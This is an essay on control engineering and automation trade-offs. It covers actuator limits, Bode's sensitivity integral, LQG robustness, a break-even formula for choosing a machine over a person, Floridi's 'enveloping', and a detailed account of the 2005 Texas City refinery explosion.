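The usual remedy, anti-windup, feeds the difference between the commanded and actual valve positions back into the integral term to keep that term from building up. In the cruise-control simulation, this removes the large overshoot. Anti-windup lets a controller leave saturation promptly but does not add cooling capacity.

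### How good control hides a shrinking margin

Suppose the cooling water warms up in summer and can no longer remove more than 800 kW of heat. The edge moves from 90 °C to about 86.8 °C. This shift doesn't show in the temperature during normal running, because the controller opens the valve a little further and keeps the reactor at 80 °C. The two-minute pump failure that the reactor survived in winter now causes a runaway.

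| Maximum cooling | Temperature in normal running | Valve opening in normal running | Edge | Longest pump failure the reactor survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kW | 80 °C | 50% | 90.0 °C | 144 seconds |
| 800 kW | 80 °C | 63% | 86.8 °C | 108 seconds |
| 600 kW | 80 °C | 83% | 82.6 °C | 48 seconds |
| 510 kW | 80 °C | 98% | 80.3 °C | 6 seconds |

Someone who judges the reactor by its temperature would see the same performance in every row. The valve position reveals the loss of margin, but only if somebody records it and knows what it should be. An alarm set at 80% valve opening would give warning well before a temperature alarm could. This is a simple example of the visible boundaries Rasmussen recommended.

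A steady temperature also gives managers less reason to clean or repair the cooler. *Robustness and complexity* (Frank, 2023) describes a similar effect in biology. When an organism reliably corrects errors in its components, natural selection on those components weakens, and they may become less reliable. Natural selection is very different from a maintenance budget, but Rasmussen expected layered defences in industry to deteriorate for much the same reason.

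### Limits that apply to any controller

*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) gives a general argument for why an edge like the reactor's must exist. A process is unstable if small errors grow when nothing corrects them. Every actuator has a maximum force or flow, so an unstable process that gets far enough from its target moves away faster than the actuator can bring it back. The argument covers linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, and applies to limits on an actuator's speed as well as its strength.

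Stein illustrated this with a simulation of the X-29, an experimental American aircraft that was unstable without its computers. The simulated aircraft responded normally to small commands. Larger commands drove its control surfaces to their maximum speed, and with slightly larger ones it went out of control. In 1989 a prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter, also unstable by design, crashed on landing. Stein reported that the media were blaming the way the control laws behaved when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed, although the official findings were not yet out.

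The argument proves that an unstable process has an edge, but it does not prove the two-curve picture's implication that better performance inside the envelope must bring the edge closer.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proposed a more general limit in 1956, the law of requisite variety. Variety here means the number of distinct states that something can take. In logarithmic form, as *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013) presents it, the law is

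*V*_O ≥ *V*_D − *V*_R

where the three terms are the varieties of the outcomes, the disturbances and the regulator's responses. With eight disturbances and only four responses, for example, at least two different outcomes remain. To guarantee a single outcome, the regulator needs eight responses.

The law assumes that each disturbance needs its own response. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) warns that much of the law's result comes from counting disturbances this way, and that the law applies to a real system only if the assumption holds. The assumption often fails in practice. For example, one valve setting can deal with 100 kW of extra heat whether the heat came from a richer feed or a hot day.

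*Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats the weak heater as a case of insufficient variety, but this seems a poor fit. A heater with a thousand settings, all of 5 kW or less, has plenty of variety but still cannot cope with the blizzard. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) identifies this gap in Ashby's law and argues that a larger-scale change in the environment needs a larger-scale response.

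Ashby's law explains sensor failure better, because it implies that a regulator can regulate no more than its capacity to receive and pass on information allows. A stuck thermometer conveys no information, so the controller cannot correct any disturbance, however many valve settings it has. Like Stein's argument, the law proves a limit but not a trade-off, because a designer could add responses to rare disturbances without worsening the responses to common ones.

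### Bode's integral

The American engineer Hendrik Bode proved a trade-off in sensitivity, *S*, which is the ratio of a disturbance's effect with feedback to its effect without feedback. A sensitivity of 0.1 means that feedback removes 90% of the effect, and a sensitivity of 2 means that feedback doubles it. Sensitivity depends on frequency, so a controller may, for instance, suppress slow changes in temperature and amplify faster ones.

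Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, gives the formula as

∫₀^∞ ln|*S*(*jω*)| *dω* = π Σ Re(*p*ᵢ)

where *ω* is frequency and the *p*ᵢ are the unstable poles, which represent how fast errors grow without control. The formula holds for every controller that stabilises a linear system with one input and one output, provided that the loop's response dies away fast enough at high frequencies.

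If the process and controller are both stable on their own, the right-hand side is zero. Any improvement at some frequencies must then be matched by an equal deterioration at others, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the process is unstable, the total deterioration must exceed the total improvement. Stein compared the control designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

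Stein argued that this trade-off matters because real equipment behaves predictably only up to a certain frequency, which he called the available bandwidth. All the deterioration has to fit below that frequency, so demanding better performance produces a higher peak in sensitivity. If designers could spread the deterioration over an unlimited range of frequencies, the trade-off would be nearly harmless. Halving the sensitivity over one unit of frequency, for example, would require raising it by only about 7% over ten units.

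A high peak makes the envelope narrower. The peak's reciprocal measures how close the loop is to instability, so a loop with a higher peak tolerates a smaller change in the process. For a simplified sensitivity curve, Grauer derives the lowest possible peak as

*M* = exp[(π*p* + Ω₁)/Ωₐ]

Here *p* is the unstable pole, Ω₁ is roughly the frequency up to which the designer wants good performance, and Ωₐ is the available bandwidth. Stein's values for the X-29 were 6, 3 and 40 radians per second, which give a peak of about 1.75. Phase margin is the extra lag a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. The largest he could achieve with this curve was 35°, but the military standard was 45°. Several design teams had argued for years over who was at fault, but no controller could have met the standard with that bandwidth and performance target.

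Grauer, a NASA engineer, confirmed Stein's general conclusion but disputed his explanation of the bandwidth. Stein had attributed the limit of 40 partly to fuselage bending, but other NASA documents put the first such vibrations at about 70. Grauer's more detailed models of the X-29 show the same trend as Stein's formula. In the normal digital control mode, as the unstable pole rises from 1.5 to 5.1 radians per second across three flight conditions, the peak sensitivity rises from 1.3 to 2.7 and the phase margin falls from 49° to 35°. The two X-29s still made 374 test flights, after the authorities relaxed the standard for them.

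Delay imposes a similar limit. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) analyses a person balancing a stick on one hand. If the person watches a point high enough on the stick, the worst-case amplification of errors in what they see is at least exp(*τp*), where *τ* is the person's reaction delay and *p* is the exponential rate at which the stick's tilt grows without control. Shorter sticks have a higher *p*. With a typical delay of 0.3 seconds, the minimum amplification is about 2.6 for a stick with an effective length of 1 metre and 6.5 for one of 25 centimetres. No controller with the same delay, human or computer, can do better.

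The same formula shows why the reactor becomes harder to control as it approaches its edge. Its unstable pole is proportional to its heat output, so the pole doubles between 80 and 90 °C. With a one-minute delay, the minimum amplification of thermometer errors rises from about 1.23 to 1.52.

Bode's integral still does not prove the two-curve picture. It describes a trade-off between performance at different frequencies, while the horizontal axis of the picture shows operating conditions. The two are connected only through the stability margin, and the connection is strong only where bandwidth is scarce. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) relates the constraint to how much faster the controlled system is than the uncontrolled one. This suggests that modest demands on a stable process should involve only a small trade-off.

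### Optimal controllers without a guaranteed margin

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is a controller designed by mathematical optimisation. It minimises a weighted total of squared errors and squared control effort over time, and it needs a measurement of every variable that describes the state of the process.

The LQR combines good performance with a wide guaranteed margin. According to *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023), it remains stable if the actuator's effect is more than half of what the designer assumed, with no upper limit, or if the loop has up to 60° of extra lag. If warm water cut the effect of each valve movement in the reactor by 20%, the loop would stay well within this range until the valve saturated. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares an LQR-based aircraft controller with a rival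 design whose margins are just as large at the flight condition studied. The LQR has the advantage of guaranteed margins at every condition a production aircraft must cover.

In most real systems, some variables cannot be measured, and measurements of the rest are noisy. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller therefore adds an estimator, which calculates the most likely state of the process from the available readings. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle proved by counterexample that LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margin.

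The process in Doyle's example is unstable and has two state variables. Its controller fails if the actuator's effect exceeds the assumed value by a fraction 1/(*df*), where

*f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and *d* = 2 + √(4 + *σ*)

The designer raises *q* to penalise errors more heavily and *σ* to allow for stronger disturbances. Both *d* and *f* are at least 4, so the controller can tolerate an increase of at most 1/16, or 6.25%. As the designer asks for tighter control, the tolerance shrinks towards zero.

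*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives an example of a controller that is optimal by its own criterion but stable only if the actuator's effect is between 98.02% and 100.07% of the assumed value. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) say that such a controller may work very well at the assumed value but be unstable at 90% or 110% of it.

Doyle's proof rules out a general guarantee of robustness for LQG controllers, so engineers have to check the margin for each design. Particular designs can still tolerate some error in the model, and *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) calculates how much a given design can withstand.

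*Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) compares LQG controllers with LIGO's existing hand-tuned one and finds a trade-off between performance and phase margin. Every LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor phase margin. Adding a limit on worst-case amplification to the optimisation improves the margins. These results apply to one instrument, but they show the problem also arises outside textbook counterexamples.

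### Highly optimised tolerance

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle extended the idea from controllers to complex systems in general. They argued that design or evolution can produce systems that are efficient and robust against the uncertainties they were designed for, but hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances.

For example, suppose a forester has a limited budget for firebreaks and knows that lightning nearly always strikes the western ridge. The forester gets the most timber on average by putting many firebreaks on the ridge and few elsewhere. Ordinary fires then stay small, but a campfire in the east, which the forester considered very unlikely, can burn most of the forest.

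Carlson and Doyle also predicted that the sizes of failures in such systems would follow a power law, so very large failures would be rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

Their argument suggests a trade-off but doesn't prove one for systems in general. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) describes it as an argument from simple models that optimisation under uncertainty "might" have these effects. The result also depends on what the designer optimises. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) added risk aversion to the model and found that an engineer who accepts some loss of average performance can make disasters rare. Their forester would leave some firebreaks in the east. On this account, much of the fragility comes from choosing to maximise average performance.

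### When robustness costs performance, and when it need not

When a design already gets all it can from its equipment, optimising it further must reduce its robustness. The reactor's owner can produce about 41% more by running it at 85 °C, but with the same cooler the distance to the edge falls from 10 °C to 5 °C. Similarly, the X-29's designers could not have improved its performance at low frequencies without accepting a higher peak in sensitivity.

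Retuning a badly tuned controller can improve both its stability margin and its overshoot. Åström and Murray compare two sets of tuning rules on a model of an atomic force microscope. The widely used Ziegler–Nichols rules, from the 1940s, give a stability margin of 0.31 and a large overshoot in the control signal. A modified version nearly doubles the margin to 0.61 and reduces the overshoot.

Even for a well-tuned controller, the performance lost to robustness depends on the process. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) compares a controller optimised for normal conditions with one that also protects against worst-case disturbances. It sets an upper bound on how much worse the robust controller performs in normal conditions. This bound is small when the actuators can easily influence every part of the system's behaviour, but the loss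 can be large when disturbances strongly affect some part of it. A later extension, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023), finds that weak actuators and poor measurements compound each other, making the trade-off more severe.

The owner can also buy more cooling capacity. A 2,000 kW cooler would move the reactor's edge to 100 °C without affecting its performance at 80 °C. However, each further 10 °C of margin requires doubling the cooler's capacity again, because the heat output also doubles.

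Several design methods widen the range of process behaviour that a controller can handle, although none gives an actuator more power. In robust control, engineers design one controller for a set of possible processes. The reactor's engineers might accept somewhat slower correction so that the controller works for any cooling effect between 70% and 120% of normal.

Gain scheduling stores different gains for different operating conditions. The X-29's gains changed with flight condition, and the reactor's controller could use a gain of 100 kW per degree at 80 °C and a higher one at 96 °C. A scheduled controller selects its gains using a measurement of the operating condition, so a faulty sensor can make it use the wrong ones.

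Adaptive control estimates the behaviour of the process during operation and adjusts the gains to match. It can follow changes that nobody put in a schedule, such as a catalyst that slowly loses activity, but it can make faults harder to detect. Safety-critical systems often run several copies of a controller and disconnect any copy whose output differs too much from the rest. Stein pointed out that if each copy adapts separately to its own noisy sensors, the outputs of healthy copies drift apart, and the difference eventually exceeds any fixed threshold. Engineers can prevent this by making the copies share their data, but the communication equipment then has to be highly reliable too.

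## When does peak performance count for little?

A machine that fails sharply at the edge of its envelope can still be worth using, provided it seldom reaches the edge or does little damage there. The stricter rule in *Automation Conundrum* rests on three premises:

1. Inside its envelope, the machine does better than a person.
2. Outside its envelope, the machine does much worse than a person.
3. Nobody can always keep conditions inside the envelope.

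Therefore, the argument goes, the machine's peak performance should not decide whether to use it.

This conclusion doesn't follow without numbers for how often a machine leaves its envelope and how much harm results. A machine that spends one minute a year outside its envelope fits all three premises, but few people would give it up unless that minute was disastrous.

### Better inside, much worse outside?

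Some automated systems have no peak in performance. Gerd Gigerenzer's *Psychological AI* (2023) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that scores the risk posed by criminal defendants. US courts have consulted it on more than a million people, but it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. A court might still choose such a program because it is cheap and quick, but then the savings have to count as part of its performance, along with any new costs.

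How much performance the machine loses outside its envelope depends on the process, as the weak heater and the reactor showed. A steep drop can also do little harm. A dishwasher that stops halfway through its cycle loses all its performance at once, but the only result is dirty dishes.

The loss also depends on how well a person would have coped with the same conditions. If the person would have done just as badly, the machine's failure is no reason to prefer the person, even if the machine's performance fell sharply.

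### The break-even share of time

Let *A*_in be the value of an hour of the machine's work inside its envelope, and *A*_out the value of an hour outside it. *H*_in and *H*_out are the values of a person's work in the same two sets of conditions. If a share *p* of all hours falls inside the envelope, the average values are

machine: *pA*_in + (1 − *p*)*A*_out

person: *pH*_in + (1 − *p*)*H*_out

The machine gains *A*_in − *H*_in in every hour inside and loses *H*_out − *A*_out in every hour outside. The two choices are equally good when the gains equal the losses:

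*p*(*A*_in − *H*_in) = (1 − *p*)(*H*_out − *A*_out)

Solving for *p* gives the break-even share, *p*∗:

*p*∗ = (*H*_out − *A*_out) / [(*A*_in − *H*_in) + (*H*_out − *A*_out)]

The machine is the better choice on average if it spends more than this share of its time inside.

Suppose the machine's work is worth 10 points an hour inside its envelope, and the person's is worth 7 there and 5 outside. The table shows three invented cases. In the mildest, the machine loses 20 points for each hour outside, perhaps because a robot spoils some parts. In the other two it loses 400 points an hour, as if the robot wrecked itself, but one of these robots has a fallback. In 90% of the excursions, the fallback switches the robot to slow but safe work worth 3 points an hour.

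| Value of the machine's hour outside | Break-even share of time inside | Hours outside it can afford in every 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 89.3% | 107 |
| −400 | 99.3% | 7 |
| −400, with a fallback that catches 90% | 93.4% | 66 |

Even in the −400 case, the break-even share is 99.3%, so requiring conditions to stay in range all the time is too strict whenever the loss is finite. In practice, though, 99.3% may be as hard to guarantee as 100%.

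With the same numbers, suppose the machine without a fallback spends 99% of its time inside. It averages 5.9 points an hour, and the person averages 6.98. Raising the machine's peak from 10 to 11 adds 0.99 points, which still leaves it slightly behind. Halving the time outside adds 2.05, and installing the fallback adds about 3.6, so either change would put the machine ahead. Peak performance counts for little here because one hour outside cancels the machine's advantage from 135 hours inside. It still matters, since a machine with a peak of 12 would beat the person without any other change.

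The break-even share depends heavily on the quality of the fallback. If the fallback caught 99% of the excursions instead of 90%, the break-even share would fall from 93.4% to about 67%. However, a fallback can also take over when nothing is wrong. If the fallback that catches 90% did this in a fifth of the hours inside the envelope, the break-even share would rise to 96.4%.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* proposes a similar expected-value criterion for choosing between a person and an automated fault detector. The criterion accounts for how often each misses a fault or raises a false alarm, the value of right and wrong decisions, and how common faults are.

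The "cliff-edge" principle in *To automate or not to automate* would still reject a machine that hands part of the task back to a person, even though this arrangement can be the best one available under the invented numbers. The disagreement is therefore about the numbers, mainly whether a person who has been watching a machine can catch 90% of its failures.

### Is 95% most of the time worse than a steady 80%?

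*Automation Conundrum* suggests that a system that runs at 95% efficiency for 99% of the time and fails completely for the other 1% may be inferior to one that always runs at 80%. This is false on output alone, because the first system averages about 94% (0.99 × 95%), against 80% for the second.

The claim can hold only if failures do harm beyond the lost output. With *C* as the extra cost of a failed hour, the steady system is better when

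94.05 − 0.01*C* < 80

which means that *C* has to exceed 1,405 points. That is about 15 hours of the machine's normal output.

For some machines 15 hours is not much. Suppose a bottling line jams for one hour in every hundred. If the workers can simply clear the jam and restart the line, the fast line easily beats the steady one. If each jam also breaks a part that takes another 16 hours to replace, the fast line runs for 83 hours in every hundred and averages about 79%, slightly less than the steady line. The essay's claim is therefore wrong if the 1% already includes repairs, but may be right if it doesn't.

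Averaging is also based on the assumption that good hours can make up for bad ones. Bottles can be stored in a warehouse, so a surplus on Monday covers a shortage on Tuesday. But oxygen delivered to a hospital's patients on Monday doesn't help them if the supply system fails on Tuesday, and a failed hour in that system is far worse than a loss of 1,405 points.

### Why demonstrations flatter the machine

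Buyers rarely know how much time a machine will spend outside its envelope. *Automation Conundrum* points out that demonstrations and pilot projects usually take place in ideal conditions, so they show the peak but not the drop on either side. In the example, a demonstration held entirely inside the envelope would show 10 points against 7, no matter how the machine performed outside it. A longer demonstration would not reveal the drop, because the conditions would be the same.

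A trial in realistic conditions can also mislead buyers. If the machine with −400 excursions and no fallback spends 2% of its hours outside its range, its true average is 1.8 points, compared with the person's 6.96. If excursions are independent and equally likely in any hour, about 36% of buyers who try the machine for 50 hours will see none and will record an average of 10. A buyer would need about 400 hours without an excursion to be 95% confident that the machine's share of hours outside its range is below break-even. Excursions that come in clusters, as snow does, require a longer trial, and a 400-hour trial in summer would not show how the machine performs in winter.

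Service records can have the same bias. If operators switch a machine off when conditions look bad, its average performance covers only the hours when they trusted it. Robotaxi records, for example, reflect the places and weather in which companies choose to run the vehicles.

Google Flu Trends was tested only on conditions inside its performance range. The system estimated the rate of flu-related doctor visits from Google searches. Gigerenzer recounts that Google's engineers trained it on data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on data from 2007 to 2008. It had learned that flu is common in winter and rare in summer. When swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, the system underestimated doctor visits for months.

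The engineers responded by increasing the number of variables from 45 to about 160. The new version overestimated visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google shut the system down in 2015.

Gigerenzer and his colleagues later compared Flu Trends with a rule that repeats the most recent week's figure. Between 2007 and 2015, the rule's average error was 9%, compared with 20% for Flu Trends. The rule did better in every one of those years, including those without an unusual epidemic, so Flu Trends fits the two-curve picture less well than its collapse in 2009 suggests. The engineers' original test could have shown that the rule was better only if they had included it as a benchmark.

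Gigerenzer distinguishes two kinds of test. In "out-of-sample" prediction, developers hold back part of a data set and see how well the system predicts it. In "out-of-population" prediction, they try the system on a different population, such as the patients of another hospital, or on the future, when conditions may have changed. Only the second kind can show much about how the system performs outside its envelope.

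### Making the world fit the machine

Engineers have long built suitable conditions around their machines, so the weakest premise is that nobody can keep conditions inside the envelope. Trains on rails need no steering, and fences keep people and cattle off the track. In a factory, a cage keeps workers clear of a robot's arm, and a fixture delivers every part at the same angle. When the robot in *Automation Conundrum* fails on a rotated part, the fault lies partly in how the part was delivered.

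The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2019), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, calls this "enveloping". He took the word from robotics, where a robot's envelope is the physical space within which it can work successfully. A dishwasher, for example, is a simple machine in a waterproof box that provides the conditions it needs, rather than a humanoid robot standing at a sink. Amazon likewise designs warehouses around its robotic shelves.

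Floridi explains why this works by separating a task's difficulty from its complexity. Difficulty is the skill a task requires, such as the finger control needed to tie a shoelace. Complexity is the amount of computation it requires, in steps and memory. Machines handle complexity well and difficulty badly, so designers benefit from turning a difficult task into a complex one. Nike's 2016 self-lacing shoe did this by replacing the knot with a sensor, a motor and cables that tighten the shoe according to a pressure calculation.

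Researchers in Madrid built an 80 kg humanoid robot that could iron a shirt once somebody had put the shirt on the board. Floridi doubted that such robots were the future and expected box-like machines that take in wrinkled clothes and return them ironed.

More capable machines need less enveloping, so engineers can work on either the machine or its surroundings. Floridi thought a driverless shuttle could plausibly work at an airport, where the operator controls nearly everything, but not on his village's school run, with its snow and missing signals. Robotaxis have since begun carrying passengers in ordinary city traffic, which falls between the two.

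Gigerenzer reaches a similar position from psychology. His "stable-world principle" is that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, such as chess. He argues that human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty, often by using one or two cues and ignoring the rest. In an interview in Kanebridge News' *A Psychologist Explains How AI and Algorithms Are Changing Our Lives*, he concluded that to get the most out of AI, "we have to make the world more predictable".

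The principle gives a useful first guess about where a machine will do well, but it has exceptions. In one flu-forecasting study that Gigerenzer cites, no complex model beat simply repeating last week's figure when forecasting one or two weeks ahead. At three to four weeks, a neural network did best, although the flu was no more stable over the longer period. Most of his evidence comes from forecasting, and a system that can observe a change and respond to it may cope better than one that has to predict it.

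Gigerenzer's work also implies a limit on where the break-even formula applies. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, distinguish risk, in which people know all the options, consequences and probabilities, from uncertainty, in which they do not. They recommend probability theory only for risk. The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed the modern theory of expected utility, thought it "ridiculous" to apply that theory to something as open-ended as planning a picnic. The break-even formula needs a value for *p*, but nobody can estimate how often a machine will meet conditions that nobody has thought of.

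A buyer can still use the formula in reverse, to work out that a machine must spend 99.3% of its time inside its envelope and then ask whether anyone could credibly promise that. Enveloping makes such a promise easier to give, because a fence reduces both the number of things that can happen and how often they happen. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019) similarly argues that designers of connected devices can write comprehensive rules more easily for a restricted environment, but warns that enveloping can be too restrictive and has yet to be proven for such devices.

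### What it costs to hold the range, and who pays

Floridi saw no mathematical barrier to enveloping most tasks, but he named ingenuity, economic cost and what users want as limits. Keeping a machine within its performance range means buying equipment and giving up some uses. *Towards Robotic Things in Society* (2019) describes putting beacons in a shopping mall so that drones can locate themselves precisely. Somebody has to install and maintain the beacons, and the drones can't use them outside the building.

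We can use the invented numbers to calculate an upper limit on what enveloping is worth. Suppose the machine with −400 excursions spends 98% of its time inside, and better surroundings would raise this to 99.9%. Its average would then rise from 1.8 points to 9.59. The owner could instead use the person in the existing surroundings, who averages 6.96, so the improvement is worthwhile only if its expense is equivalent to less than 2.63 points an hour.

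The owner may not bear the whole burden of adapting the surroundings. If this takes 1 point an hour from the owner and 2 from other people, the owner has a net gain of 1.63 points, but everyone together has a net loss of 0.37. In a factory this is a fairly small problem, because the firm that profits from the robot usually also pays for the cage. On a public road, taxpayers may pay for clearer lane markings, and pedestrians may lose places to cross. People already keep out of the way of trains and trams, and most would probably think that a fair exchange for a railway, but they might not accept the same restrictions in every street.

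Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, earlier warned that technologies might shape the environment so thoroughly that people have to adjust to them, because that is the best or only way to make things work. He called the burdens of adjusting "anthropological costs". They are easy to leave out of *A*_in because they fall on people who never chose the machine, and nobody records them.

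Keeping conditions within the machine's range is also a permanent expense, and managers are tempted to cut it. Fences and lane markings may deteriorate for months without causing trouble, so they are the kind of defence that Rasmussen expected to erode under cost pressure. If neglect reduced the share of time inside the range from 99.9% to 99%, the machine's average would fall from 9.59 points to 5.9, and the person would again be the better choice. The machine would still score 10 in a demonstration inside the range, because the machine itself would not have deteriorated.

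## What happens when a process plant leaves its range?

Refineries and chemical plants have relied on automatic control for decades, and it works well while a plant runs steadily. At BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, one control-room operator and three colleagues outdoors normally ran three process units, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. At another BP refinery, near Toledo, Ohio, a single control-room operator usually oversaw five process units and a flare, according to the board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). Both reports describe what happened when a plant left the conditions in which so few people could run it.

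### Normal running, and how often plants leave it

Three-term controllers do most of the routine work in a process plant, each regulating one temperature, pressure, flow or level. Many plants add model-predictive control, which forecasts how the process will respond when several valves move at once. The controller calculates the moves that best keep every variable within its limits, makes the first move, then measures the result and calculates again.

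Much of the gain comes from reducing variation. Suppose a distillation tower's product may contain at most 2% impurity, and a purer product takes more fuel. If the impurity has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, an operator who wants to stay three standard deviations inside the limit has to aim for 1.4%. A controller that halves the standard deviation lets the operator aim for 1.7% and save fuel without making more off-grade product.

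The saving reduces the margin, though, because the average is now 0.3 points from the limit instead of 0.6. If an unusual batch of crude oil adds 0.4 points before either controller can respond, the old arrangement reaches 1.8% and the new one 2.1%, which is over the 2% limit. Exceeding an impurity limit is usually just a commercial loss. A plant that treats a pressure or temperature limit the same way uses better control to increase output and reduces its safety margin, as Rasmussen expected people to do with any safety improvement.

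Many controllers perform much worse than this. In 2002, Lane Desborough and Randy Miller of Honeywell, a maker of control systems, published the work behind the survey of eleven thousand controllers that Åström and Murray cite. They rated only about a third of the controllers acceptable or better, and found about another third in manual, with a person setting the valve. The figures are more than twenty years old and may not describe plants today, but they show that a controller's presence on a plant diagram is weak evidence that it is controlling the process.

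Start-ups, shutdowns and upsets take a plant far from the conditions for which engineers tuned its controllers. Vessels are empty or cold, flows begin at zero, and some instruments are outside their measuring range. In 1996 Amoco, which owned the Texas City refinery before its merger with BP, reviewed 15 years of its operations and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during start-ups than in normal running. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, put the ratio at five. The two organizations may have counted different things, but both found that incidents were more likely during start-ups. Rasmussen's 1969 review of nuclear accidents lacked such a comparison with normal running.

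People also have the least time to spare in these periods. BP had calculated that running the three Texas City units steadily took the control-room operator about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift. One study cited by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that workload more than doubled during upsets. If the three units took equal shares of the operator's time, doubling the work on one would bring the total to 14 hours.

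### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, workers at Texas City were restarting a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. The tower was 170 feet (52 metres) tall and separated raffinate, a flammable liquid used in petrol, into light and heavy parts. In normal operation only the bottom few feet held a pool of liquid, so the level instrument covered a five-foot span that ended about 9 feet above the base. Under the procedure, operators were supposed to hold the level at 50% of that span, 6.5 feet above the base, with the outlet valve under automatic control.

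The night crew filled the tower until the instrument read 99%. The real level was about 13 feet, already above the instrument's range. An alarm linked to the instrument had come on at 72%. A separate switch should have set off another alarm at about 78%, but it failed and nobody noticed. The operator who filled the tower left about an hour before his shift ended, and the day crew could learn little more from the logbook than that the unit contained some raffinate.

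The day operator restarted the flow at 9:51 a.m. He had closed the outlet valve because he believed the heavy product was not supposed to go to storage. His colleagues outdoors had understood the instruction differently. For the next three hours, liquid entered the tower at about 20,000 barrels a day and almost none flowed out.

| Time | Level on the display | Real level |
|---|---|---|
| Early morning | 99% (about 9 feet) | 13 feet |
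| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (8.65 feet) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (8 feet) | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

Once liquid covered the instrument, its reading depended on the liquid's density instead of its depth. The furnace was warming the liquid and making it less dense, so the reading fell while the tower filled. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower heated up, so the slowly falling reading looked like part of an ordinary start-up. The second alarm had not sounded, which seemed to confirm this. The tower had a sight glass for checking the level by eye, but it had been too dirty to use for several years.

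The flow meters could have exposed the error. One showed 20,000 barrels a day going in, and another wrongly showed about 4,100 coming out. Even with the wrong outflow figure, the readings implied that the tower was gaining about 16,000 barrels a day, enough to raise the level by roughly 30 feet an hour. But the two flows appeared on different screens, and the procedure did not require the operator to compare them.

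By 12:41 p.m. the rising liquid had compressed the gas above it and raised the pressure in the tower. The crew had seen high pressure in earlier start-ups and blamed overheating at the bottom. They vented some gas, cut the fuel to the furnace and began to open the outlet valve. Hot liquid started to leave at 12:59 and passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed. This extra heat made the contents of the tower swell, and at 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top.

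The overflow filled a pipe running down the side of the tower, and the liquid's weight forced open three relief valves. In six minutes, about 51,900 gallons passed through them into a drum and stack of 1950s design. The drum was too small to hold the liquid, which shot out of the top of the stack. The stack had no flare to burn off escaping fuel, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion, at 1:20 p.m., killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors, none of whom were needed for the start-up. They were in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum.

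The level controller was outside its range because the liquid was no longer within the instrument's five-foot span. Yet it would probably have prevented the accident if the crew had left it on. The reading was still 78% at 1:04 p.m., well above the 50% target, so the controller would have kept opening the outlet valve despite the faulty instrument, provided that the storage tank had room. This doesn't fit the two-curve picture well, because the controller's crude response would have been the right one, and people had taken over from it.

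They had a reason to do so. The level often swung up and down during start-ups, and operators found it easier to control by hand. If the level fell too far, liquid would stop flowing to the furnace, and an automatic trip would shut the furnace down and halt the start-up. No automatic device protected the tower from overfilling. Operators therefore stayed well away from the low-level boundary, which they knew about, and moved towards a high-level boundary they didn't know about. Over 19 start-ups in five years, the high-level alarm was on for more than 50 hours and the low-level alarm for about five.

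This history closely fits Rasmussen's account of drift. In 15 of the 19 start-ups, including the last, the level rose above the instrument's range. Engineers and supervisors said they were unaware of the departures from procedure, although the control system had recorded them. The 18 harmless start-ups proved little about safety, because even with a 15% chance of disaster each time, there would have been about a 5% chance of getting through all of them without one.

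Cost pressure had contributed to the accident in other ways. BP cut fixed costs at the refinery by nearly 25% in 1999 and combined two control-room jobs into one, then later added a third unit to that job. The refinery's central training staff fell from 28 to eight. Internal reviews had called for a second control-room operator during start-ups, but BP assigned none that morning. The operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Supervisors knew that the level instrument needed repair but decided that the maintenance schedule left too little time to fix it. In 2004 the refinery's managers wrote that their strategy would require staff to work within "the shrinking margin for error".

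The savings from staff cuts were small compared with the cost of the accident. A 1994 review for Amoco estimated that cutting staff by 18% at Texas City and another refinery would save $22–33 million. If that was an annual figure, the accident cost more than $1.5 billion, or at least 45 years of such savings. This doesn't show that the staff cuts caused the accident, but it does show how rare such an accident would have to be for the cuts to save money overall.

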